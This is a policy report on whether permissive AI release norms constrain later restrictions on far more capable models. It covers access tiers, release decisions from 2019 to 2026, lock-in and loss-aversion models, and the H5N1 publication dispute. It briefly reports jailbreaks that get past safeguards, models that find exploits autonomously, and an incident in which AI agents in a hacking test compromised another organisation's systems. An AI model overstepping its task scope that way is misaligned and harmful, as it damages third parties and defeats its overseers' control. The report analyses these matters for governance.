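# How today's permissive deployment norms might constrain restrictions on far more capable AI models

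## Kinds of access to AI models, and how release has changed since 2019

AI companies train large general-purpose models, programs that write prose and computer code, answer questions, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have mostly offered each new frontier model to the public soon after building it, and users have come to expect this. That expectation raises the political question of whether anyone could later withhold a far more dangerous model.

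The models on sale in late 2026 are already very capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model can find previously unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and build attacks on them with no person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it assembled a chain of attacks on a hardened browser that ran commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a web file. Models have also become better at research. Claude Mythos 5, from the rival developer Anthropic, worked on a genomics problem for over a week, largely by itself, and trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being a hundredth of its size.

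OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that GPT-2, then the company's newest model, produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics. In this report, a "far more capable" model is one that surpasses Astra and Mythos 5 by so much that its misuse, or its own unauthorised actions, could do damage that the protections of 2026 would not contain.

### The steps of access

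*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to AI models into six levels, from fully closed, where no outsider can use the model, to fully open, where anyone can copy it. Five kinds of access matter most for later restrictions, and the main difference between them is how much the developer can still change or take back.

At the closed end, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The developer can retrain it, lock it away or delete it without any customer losing anything. Astra was at this stage on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI chose to announce this, but outsiders often don't know that a model exists at this stage, so they can't demand access to it. Internal use still carries risks. In what OpenAI calls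 the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised another organisation's systems, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten its controls.

The developer can then give vetted partners access on its own conditions and withdraw it from any of them later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described such an arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and that Anthropic did not plan to sell to the public. About 50 organisations got it in April 2026 to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the offer to about 150 more in June. The developer has good but not perfect control at this step because, as Solaiman points out, it cannot fully monitor whether a partner shares a screen or a password.

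A public chat service lets anyone with a browser use the model, which stays on the company's servers. The company can change the model overnight, limit its use, suspend an account or switch the model off entirely, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model behind Mythos 5. It can also add safeguards, measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. These can be selective: in Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers look for requests about hacking, about biology and chemistry, or aimed at copying the model's abilities, and an older, weaker model answers those requests instead. Early on, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

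People find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Without any other layer of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also cannot recall answers their models have already given.

A programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to a model. OpenAI launched its first API in June 2020, for a model family called GPT-3, and gave three reasons for offering an API rather than a download (OpenAI, 2020). Sales would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most small firms to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which nobody can do once a model has been openly released. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and cut off uses it found harmful.

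A developer has much the same controls over an API as over a chat service, but withdrawing a model from an API can break other firms' products. Competitors can also buy answers in bulk and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation, so some of a model's ability can spread even if the developer never releases its weights.

The last step is to release open weights, which means letting people download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them has the model, so the developer cannot take it back, and users can strip out the safeguards. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a paper by eighteen experts whom the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened, accepts open release as a lasting and positive part of the field but warns that the harms can be irrevocable and extremely hard to monitor.

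Cost still keeps many people from running large open-weight models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more. That model, made by Meta, was among the best open-weight systems in early 2025. But the developer does not control this cost, and cheaper hardware or a smaller copy of the model will lower it.

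Model weights sometimes become public without the developer's consent. In 2022, Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch.

A restriction is any limit, set by a company or a government, on who may use a model, for what, or when. By that definition, every kind of access short of open weights involves some restriction. Two common arrangements are staged release and tiered access. In a staged release, the developer expands access or releases stronger versions in steps, leaving time between them to watch for harm. Under tiered access, the public gets a model with safeguards and vetted users get a version with fewer.

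### Norm, law and company policy

Release is the default if it is what happens when nobody decides otherwise. Norms, laws and company policies can each bring that about.

A norm is a shared expectation about how the members of a group will behave, which people maintain through approval and complaint. The permissive deployment norm is the expectation that a new model will be widely available soon after its developer builds it, unless someone shows a strong reason against it. Release is therefore the default, and whoever holds a model back has to explain why. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) called the decision unusual in a field that was normally very open with its trained models. Howard reported that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly, and that one complaint was that OpenAI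 only wanted media attention. OpenAI had to justify its decision even though no law required it to publish the model.

What people expect has changed since then. The researchers of 2019 wanted the weights, and most of today's customers want a service that works.

The law can make release the default by not requiring anyone's permission. Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms in private. Privacy and consumer law had some effect, as did the prospect of lawsuits and future regulation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to powerful new models, but the framework that Fortune (2026) describes is voluntary and covers at most 30 days before wider release. Governments can also press companies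 to limit a release without passing a law. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the first case of the US government asking a company to restrict a model, GPT-5.6, before its launch.

Companies set their own release policies and can rewrite them. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a series of systems and applying the lessons of each to the next. This policy assumes that systems will be released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, requires stronger safeguards before a model that crosses a threshold can go ahead. This requirement delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, but OpenAI launched the model after judging the safeguards sufficient.

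Anthropic describes its goal as bringing advanced AI to as many users as possible, as quickly and as safely as it can. When OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 to a few partners first, it said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

Nine decisions give an idea of the range.

| Date | Model | Developer | Who got it | What the developer held back |
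|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Anyone, but only a much smaller version | The full weights, for nine months |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Approved applicants, through an API | The weights |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Anyone, free of charge | The weights |
| By early 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Anyone able to download and run it | No part of the trained model |
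| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 partner organisations | Public access |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | The public | Its answers on hacking and on most biology and chemistry |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | A few trusted partners | Public access, until 9 July |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Selected organisations first, then paying customers | The most advanced hacking abilities |
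| 6 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and others, with fewer blocks | Anthropic | Vetted security professionals, in three tiers | The same reduced blocking, from everyone else |

The wait between a model's first, limited release and its public one has shrunk. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months after its first version, having used that time to study misuse with outside partners and found no strong evidence of it. Nine weeks separated the limited release of Mythos Preview from the public release of Fable 5. GPT-5.6 went from partners to the public in 13 days, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first US frontier model to clear a government access process. The planned wait for Astra was a matter of days, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

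The shorter waits don't necessarily show a steady loosening, because they don't measure the same thing. OpenAI eventually published the same weights it had held back in 2019, whereas Fable 5 was a new model, and Anthropic had spent the intervening months on the safeguards it thought Mythos Preview lacked. Some of the speed-up therefore comes from better protection. Some of it comes from hurry, since Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that it took under three months to go from a model too disruptive for any existing safeguard to a public version.

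Practice was mixed long before 2026. Solaiman's survey of the years 2018 to 2022 lists Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as fully closed. It also shows that developers limited access to language models more often after GPT-2, and that larger models and those from big companies tended to be the most closed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that DeepMind had decided shortly before ChatGPT came out not to release Sparrow, a comparable chatbot, for security reasons. The permissive norm is therefore newer than the field, and ChatGPT's success (a million users in five days) probably did more to create it than any principle of openness.

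Public access to leading AI models is still limited. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers. Users can expect these companies to offer a hosted service fairly soon, with some of the most dangerous abilities blocked or reserved for people the company has vetted, but they cannot count on getting the model weights. Of the four leading models that Solaiman and colleagues compared in early 2025, Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of theirs, while OpenAI and Anthropic had not.

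Solaiman argued in 2023 that careful release choices for weaker systems set a precedent for stronger ones. A company that wanted to withhold a much more dangerous model could cite Gopher or Mythos Preview as a precedent. Its critics could reply that a model of the same class as Mythos Preview went on public sale nine weeks later.

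## The argument that permissive release makes later restriction harder

With precedents on both sides, past decisions alone don't show who would win a dispute over a dangerous model. The argument examined here makes a stronger claim: years of prompt release tilt such disputes towards release, even where restriction would be better. It runs like this:

1. AI companies usually make each new frontier model widely available soon after building it.
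2. People come to expect this, and firms and governments arrange their affairs around it.
3. Those expectations and arrangements raise the political cost of restricting a later model.
4. At least one later model will be dangerous enough that someone ought to restrict it, but not so obviously dangerous that a restriction would go through at any cost.
5. So society will fail to restrict some model that it ought to restrict, and it would have succeeded if companies had been more cautious earlier.

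The record of releases supports the argument's starting point for hosted services, but not for open weights. Most writers on the subject focus on how norms form and what harm they do. Hardly anyone spells out a step the argument relies on heavily, that some models will be dangerous enough to restrict but not so frightening that opposition to restricting them collapses. If no such models appear, expectations will never decide whether a model is restricted. The comparison with a more cautious past is also open to dispute, since critics think early restriction wastes credibility. And someone could accept the whole argument and still favour releasing today's models, because the benefits might outweigh the added difficulty of restricting later ones.

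### Who has made it, and how far they go

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He wrote that openness in the near term could create a kind of lock-in, making developers more likely to give away more advanced AI too. A cultural norm of openness might take root, or particular developers might make commitments that they couldn't easily back out of. Bostrom raised this only as a possibility, in a short passage of a long paper. He also saw a benefit in lock-in, because developers who trust their rivals to share the gains from advanced AI have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. A developer who planned to start open and close later would lose this benefit, since a policy that is easy to reverse isn't a credible promise to share. Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean publishing source code and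 research ideas, so applying his argument to a paid chat service takes a further step.

Two years later, the legal scholar Crootof (2019) described a prevailing norm of openness in machine learning that early leaders of the field had deliberately created. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, she wanted researchers to agree in advance on principles for withholding work, because political and market incentives favour immediate, concrete benefits over diffuse, long-term risks. That is a reason to set rules early, but she never claims that past openness constrains later decisions. If anything, her evidence suggests the opposite, since within eight months of OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2, several other groups had limited their own releases, at least one of them partly because of OpenAI's reasoning.

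The best evidence that old habits limit new controls comes from Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. It follows three attempts to share AI research more carefully: the staged release of GPT-2, the GPT-3 API, and ethics review at AI conferences. Shevlane found that delaying GPT-2 hurt OpenAI's reputation, and that people tended to start from the controls they happened to have and then pick risks those controls could address. In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS accepted nearly 2,000 papers, flagged 13 for ethical review and rejected four of those. Organisers had the formal power to reject many more, but Shevlane thinks they lacked the authority to use it.

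Shevlane's thesis is about researchers, however, and does not claim that the public will come to feel entitled to new models. Some people at OpenAI hoped that a careful release of GPT-2 would shift norms in the opposite direction, which might help with far more dangerous systems later.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report strong norms of sharing among programmers and academics, and pushback against companies that restrict access. But they argue for restraint on the grounds that open release can't be undone, which would be true even if no model had been released before. They accept that open release has done more good than harm so far, but recommend that developers withhold the weights of some highly capable models, at least initially. They assume that the field will still be able to change course when such models arrive, which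 the lock-in argument calls into question.

### A model in which openness locks in

The most explicit attempt to show how lock-in would work is a bachelor's thesis. Reddel (2020), in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, describes the openness of the AI field along eleven dimensions, such as science, source code, data, and the timing and distribution of releases. Each dimension has one of five values, from very low to very high, and the field occupies one combination of values each year. (That makes five to the eleventh power, about 49 million combinations. The thesis gives 161,051, a slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

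Next year's combination is drawn at random, but the field is more likely to move to a nearby combination than a distant one, because norms change slowly. Combinations from past years are also more likely, though this effect weakens as they age. Moves towards openness are more likely than moves away from it.

Only the bias towards openness pushes the field in a particular direction, and Reddel gives three reasons for it. Researchers and programmers like to share. Labs can expect praise for openness and risk a backlash, like the one over GPT-2, if they hold back. And nobody can retract something that others have already downloaded.

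Reddel takes the mathematics from the social scientist Scott Page. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. In this setup, known as a Pólya process, early draws strongly affect the outcome, and the share of red balls can settle anywhere. In a biased version, a blue draw adds one ball of each colour, while a red draw adds only red balls, and more of them in each round. After enough rounds, almost all the balls are red. Reddel lets red stand for openness and concludes that the field will end up locked into its most open combination, and that a timely retreat would be very hard.

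This supports the argument less than it seems to. In the biased urn, red wins whatever the early draws are. If the AI field works the same way, early permissiveness doesn't cause the lock-in, because a cautious start would lead to the same lock-in a little later. Reddel says the long-run result of the process depends on its history, but by the thesis's own definition that requires different histories to produce different long-run results, and in the biased urn they don't.

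In this model, early caution could delay the move to maximal openness. That might be enough if dangerous AI models arrive before the process is complete. Reddel concedes that the model guarantees maximal openness only after unlimited time, and that the bias might be tiny, absent, or confined to some dimensions.

Since 2020, access to hosted models has widened while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their leading models' weights closed, which fits the idea that the bias applies only to some dimensions. Reddel's later work is more guarded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should base release decisions on demonstrated safety, not precedent. It raises nearly the opposite worry, that today's choices could rule out safe openness in future. It also suggests that OpenAI's decision to delay an open-weight model for safety reasons might set a precedent for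 testing such models before release.

### Path dependence in politics

In its useful, narrower sense, path dependence means more than that history matters. It means that each step along a path makes it harder to switch to another. The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), took the idea from economics, where it helps explain why a technology that gets ahead early can stay ahead of a better one. Firms have already paid the start-up costs, users have learned the system, people gain by using what others use, and they back the option they expect to win.

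Pierson argued that such effects are often stronger in politics. People design laws and constitutions to be hard to change, and groups that gain power can use it to entrench themselves. Politicians seldom look far past the next election, and no competitor drives an inefficient public institution out of business. Reddel's example is the UN Security Council, which has the same five permanent seats as in 1945, although many people think this outdated.

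Pierson's account suggests looking at who has invested in the present arrangement for releasing AI models. Software firms have built products on APIs, AI companies have borrowed and spent on the assumption that they can sell each new model, and officials have written procedures that rely on the companies' cooperation. Timing should matter too, since a licensing rule is easier to introduce before these groups have organised. Change remains possible, but Pierson claims that it gets harder, and only actual cases can show how much harder.

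### Five mechanisms

People who make the argument tend to run together five mechanisms that work differently and have different remedies.

The precedent effect occurs when a past decision influences a later one because people demand that like cases be treated alike. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) reject this reasoning for frontier systems, arguing that wide access to weaker systems is no reason to let anyone download a frontier one. They propose open weights for teaching models and recorded, vetted access for the most capable models. Their argument is logically sound, because a model that can do far more damage isn't a like case.

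Later restriction is difficult because models improve in small steps. If companies release a slightly better model every few months, each one closely resembles the last, and a series of defensible decisions can lead to the release of a model that nobody would have released straight after GPT-2. Principles agreed in advance, like those Crootof wants, could prevent this, provided that they set a definite threshold and people still respect it when a popular model crosses it.

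Reliance is the dependence of users, firms or governments on access they already have or firmly expect. Firms lose money when a developer withdraws a model and their products break, even if the withdrawal is fair. Reliance is a much stronger argument against restricting existing models than future ones. It applies to an unreleased model only where somebody has already planned around it, perhaps by signing a contract that includes upgrades. Notice periods and compensation would reduce the harm to those who rely on access, but would not address a complaint of inconsistency.

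Models already on the market affect the case for restricting a new one even if past decisions set no precedent. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools, and each release lowers it for the next similar model. Crootof records that in 2019 AI21 Labs, a start-up, published a text generator with 345 million parameters on the grounds that the public versions of GPT-2 and a similar model called Grover were already that size. Bostrom's point about competition also applies, since if many developers have nearly the same ability, one that pauses may hand its lead to somebody less careful. Where a good substitute is available, restriction is harder mainly because it would achieve less. That may be a reason to regret the earlier release, but it doesn't show that politicians are giving in to habit.

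A government may also lack the means to restrict a model. Doing so well takes legal powers, trained testers, lists of vetted users and a way to hear appeals, and few governments will build all that for a power they never use. One safety researcher told Shevlane that a fully coordinated humanity ought to slow AI research significantly, but Shevlane comments that the field's institutions had no way to do it. The lack of means is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove without restricting any model, because a government can train testers and draft emergency powers in advance. Project Glasswing gave Anthropic some practice at vetting partners, but a company's list of partners is no substitute for a public authority.

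Finally, the permissive norm places the burden of proof on whoever wants to hold a model back. Much of the evidence of harm comes from use, so it tends to arrive after the decision to release. A clean record for earlier models also becomes an argument for releasing the next one, even if it is much more capable. Özcan and colleagues warn against that inference, writing that the absence so far of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is no evidence of their safety.

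A rule can put the burden of proof on developers even if there is no precedent for doing so. Toh and Jain would give a system the narrowest access in its tier, or move it up a tier, until its developer demonstrates its safety. A country could therefore allow the release of every model for a decade and still require the developer of the next one to show that it is safe.

### Expectations and loss aversion

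Loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built into their theory of choice, is the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. In well-known experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug asked about twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one. Loss aversion readily explains why withdrawing a model would cause more anger than never selling it. It doesn't explain anger over restricting a future model, because nobody has that model yet.

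*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes that people measure gains and losses against what they recently expected to have. Somebody who counted on a pay rise and doesn't get it feels a loss, although their pay hasn't changed. In the same way, customers who confidently expect a new model next spring would feel a ban on it as a loss. The argument depends on this, because if people measured only against what they already have, loss aversion would make it harder for the government to withdraw models already on sale, but not to withhold the next one.

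The theory also gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose access is worth V to someone, who also feels a gain or loss relative to what they expected. Gains have weight η and losses have weight ηλ, where λ is greater than 1 because losses hurt more. For someone who never expected access, getting it brings V plus a pleasant surprise, so access makes a difference of V(1 + η). For someone who was sure of it, being without it means losing V and being disappointed, so the difference is V(1 + ηλ). With η = 1 and λ = 3, values that economists often use, these differences are 2V and 4V, so access counts for twice as much when people fully expected it. With the same values, if they put the chance of access at q, it counts for 1 + q times as much as when they didn't expect it at all.

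Experiments on the theory have given mixed results. Keith Marzilli Ericson and Andreas Fuster found in 2011 that people who expected to keep a mug were less willing to swap it, but Ori Heffetz and John List found little sign of such an effect in 2014. Even a clear result about mugs would be weak evidence about national politics, where organised groups matter more than average feelings. A factor of two is best treated as an assumption that makes the argument easy to examine.

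### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative, in arbitrary units. Suppose a government restricts a model if

H(1 − s) > kV

Here H is the harm a restriction would prevent if the capability were unavailable elsewhere, and s is the share of the capability available elsewhere. V is the value of the access the restriction would remove. The factor k is 1 if people never expected access and about 2 if they did.

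Suppose V = 60 and s = 0, so that the model has no substitutes. A restriction that averts harm worth 100 fails if people expected access, because 100 is less than 120. It passes if they didn't, because 100 is more than 60. A restriction that averts harm worth 400 passes either way. Expectations therefore change the outcome only when the harm averted is between one and two times the value of access.

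| H | V | s | Harm averted, H(1 − s) | Cost if access was unexpected (k = 1) | Cost if access was expected (k = 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 120 | Depends on expectations |
| 400 | 60 | 0 | 400 | 60 | 120 | Restrict either way |
| 400 | 60 | 0.8 | 80 | 60 | 120 | Depends on expectations |
| 400 | 60 | 0.9 | 40 | 60 | 120 | Release either way |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | Depends on expectations |

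Substitutes can pull even a very dangerous model into the middle band. At H = 400, expectations don't threaten the restriction when nothing comparable is on the market, but they could defeat it when 80% of the capability is available elsewhere. At 90%, the restriction is not worth having. Earlier releases can therefore contribute by raising both k and s.

Companies and governments can also change expectations without restricting anything. If customers had thought the next model had only an even chance of reaching them, k would be 1.5 and the cost 90, so the restriction worth 100 would pass. Making it clear that release depends on test results might therefore achieve some of the benefit attributed to early restriction. This would work only if people believed it, which would be hard after a long run of models that all passed the tests.

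One objection is that people expect safety as well as access, so they should feel added danger as a loss too. Doubling both sides gives 200 for the danger against 120 for the loss of access, and the restriction passes. The argument therefore works only if people feel the loss of access more strongly than the added danger. That's plausible, since the loss of access is certain and immediate and falls on customers who know about it, while nobody can point to the people whom a restriction saved. After a serious accident, people might well feel the danger more strongly.

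It is also unclear whether a government that gives k its full weight is making a mistake. A ban does disappoint people and hurt firms that planned around the model. If k measures these losses, releasing the model at H = 100 could be the right decision by that stage, and whoever encouraged the expectation would have made the mistake. If k only reflects how loudly people complain, releasing the model is wrong.

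The common reply to this argument, that danger will eventually outweigh expectations, is true only if H grows faster than V. If both grow tenfold, so that H is 1,000 and V is 600, expectations still decide the case. Leaving aside the disappointment, the net loss to society from failing to restrict the model rises from 40 to 400.

Equal growth is plausible. The ability to find software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a model that speeds up biology could bring both cures and weapons. But V covers only the access that a restriction takes away. If vetted hospitals, laboratories and security teams kept the model, V might fall from 600 to 200. A restriction that averted most of the harm would then pass even at k = 2, where the loss would count as 400. So the argument applies most strongly to restrictions that cut everybody off, and less to tiered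 access. The case for worrying about precedent depends heavily on how H and V grow with capability, which nobody has measured well.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, opposition would be stronger when a company withdraws a model than when it withholds one of equal value, and stronger for a model with an announced launch date than for one outsiders have never heard of. Critics would complain about broken expectations and unequal treatment as well as lost benefits. Officials would sometimes drop restrictions they had judged worthwhile, mostly on moderately dangerous models. Companies and fields that have withheld things before would find it easier to do so again. The June 2026 cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are relevant to some of these predictions, as is the dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu papers, in a field where publication was also the default.

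The argument would be weaker if developers could quickly and easily restrict models that customers fully expected to be able to use. It would also be weaker if restrictions met equally strong resistance in industries with no tradition of open release, since money and convenience would then be enough to explain the resistance. If one alarming incident could overturn the norm within weeks, the lock-in would be too weak to worry about much. And if early caution made later restrictions no easier, there would be little reason to restrict weaker models for the sake of precedent, even if permissive habits did make restriction harder.

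These explanations are hard to separate because the models people most expect to get are often the ones they value most. The clearest test would compare a model that its developer had promised to release publicly with one of similar value and danger that had not been promised.

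## Publication as the default in dual-use biology

Open release was the default in biology long before it was at AI companies. Biologists expect to publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat their experiments, and their careers depend on publishing. Some of this work is dual-use, meaning that scientists do it for its benefits but its results could also help someone cause serious harm. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. A little over three months later the board changed its advice, and the journals later published both papers with their methods. The case should help show whether, and how, a habit of openness can defeat a restriction that officials want.

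### Open or classified

The American rule dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s officials feared that the Soviet bloc was getting military technology from American universities. Physics Today reported that the government had used export rules, among other powers, to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. It also reported that scientific societies protested. A National Academy of Sciences study found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open publication of fundamental research had played only a minor part.

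In September 1985, President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It made it policy that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, agencies were to use classification, and the funding agency had to consider it before awarding the grant. Agencies could add no other restrictions unless a statute provided for them. Physics Today remarked that this left no middle category between open and classified research, although agencies could still review work in progress and classify it.

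The directive's definition of fundamental research is slightly circular. It covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, so work is exempt from control because people normally publish it. That turned a custom into a legal test, so a scientist who agreed to show a paper only to selected readers might lose the protection.

Pressure for tighter control returned after somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations in 2001. In February 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, published a joint statement on publication and security. They accepted that a paper's potential harm might occasionally outweigh its benefit, but left that judgement to editors, who should in such cases ask for changes or reject the paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential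 Security Risks* notes that the editors developed this policy while the federal government was considering requirements of its own.

The Fink report, published by a National Academies committee in 2004, took a similar position. Michael Tu, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounts that the committee wanted journals to regulate themselves and Directive 189 to remain the foundation. It also warned against a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research, because vague rules would drive talented scientists away from biodefence. The lack of a category between open and secret was therefore deliberate, and there were decent reasons for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006) still described classification as the federal means of limiting fundamental research.

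The Fink committee got the advisory body it had asked for. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) began work in the summer of 2005, with voting members from biology, law and security. Its advice is not binding. Within months the government sent it research on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Scientists had sequenced the virus's genome and rebuilt the virus in a laboratory. The board unanimously recommended full publication, and the papers appeared that October.

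In 2001 Australian researchers published a paper on a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. In 2005 a leading American journal published an analysis of how a terrorist might poison the milk supply, although the US health department had asked it not to. As of 2011, the board had never advised anyone to withhold results from a research paper.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it often kills those who catch it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. Public health officials wanted to know whether the virus could ever spread easily among humans, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several groups to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

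Both groups used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do, and both produced viruses that travelled through the air between animals in separate cages. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and the strain behind the 2009 pandemic. It didn't kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus came from H5N1 alone, so it alarmed people more. According to the Congressional Research Service, Fouchier's group found that it spread less well than seasonal flu and caused milder disease. Nobody knew what it would do in humans. Neither study was designed to measure how deadly the new viruses were.

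Fouchier announced the findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the two groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. NIH had not realised that the results were dual-use until the papers reached the journals. The government then consulted the board, which advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The health department accepted the advice, and NIH announced it on 20 December. In its statement, included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), NIH promised that the government would set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing parts.

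Board members explained their unanimous recommendation in *Science* on 31 January 2012. They called it unprecedented in the life sciences and said they had weighed the harm that setting this precedent might do. By then, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers had announced a pause in this kind of experiment.

On 16 and 17 February the WHO brought together 22 people, including researchers who had done the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They agreed that full disclosure was preferable for public health. They also agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, because nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the redacted details that would satisfy national and international law. Some added that a competent scientist could work out the missing details, since the methods weren't new.

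The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NIH's director accepted both recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

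The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper would directly help someone misuse the research in the near future. They read its data as showing a virus that spread through the air between ferrets and appeared to be as harmful as the H5N1 strain it came from. The majority did not think the data showed a virus with both properties. The dissenters also doubted the benefits, because flu monitoring systems were not able to spot a dangerous new strain in real time, and watching for the laboratory's mutations might distract from more important ones in nature. One dissenter complained to NIH, which had funded the experiments, that the review process was flawed. According to Tu, the complaint was that NIH had picked speakers and briefings that favoured publication. NIH replied in writing.

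### The Dutch licence

Even after approval in Washington, the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence, because it treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export of controlled technology. A Dutch presentation published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), says officials saw a licence as the only instrument available. Dutch scientists complained of censorship and a threat to academic freedom, and Fouchier at first said he would ignore the requirement. Publishing without a licence could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later.

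Fouchier's side then went to court over the principle. The dispute was about whether the work fell under exemptions in the European Union's export rules for "basic scientific research" and for information already in the public domain. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* sets out the arguments. Fouchier said the aim was general knowledge of how flu viruses become airborne, and that every technique was already in the literature. The ministry answered that making this particular virus airborne was a practical goal, and that known methods had led to new results. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the ministry and held that judges should read the exemptions narrowly, since the rules exist mainly to stop the spread of weapons. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the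 ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a permit.

In 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled that judgment without deciding who was right. Fouchier had received a licence with no conditions, so he had nothing to gain from a ruling. (Accounts disagree about the date. UNODA gives 22 June, while Charatsis notes that the Dutch judiciary's website published the decision on 15 July.)

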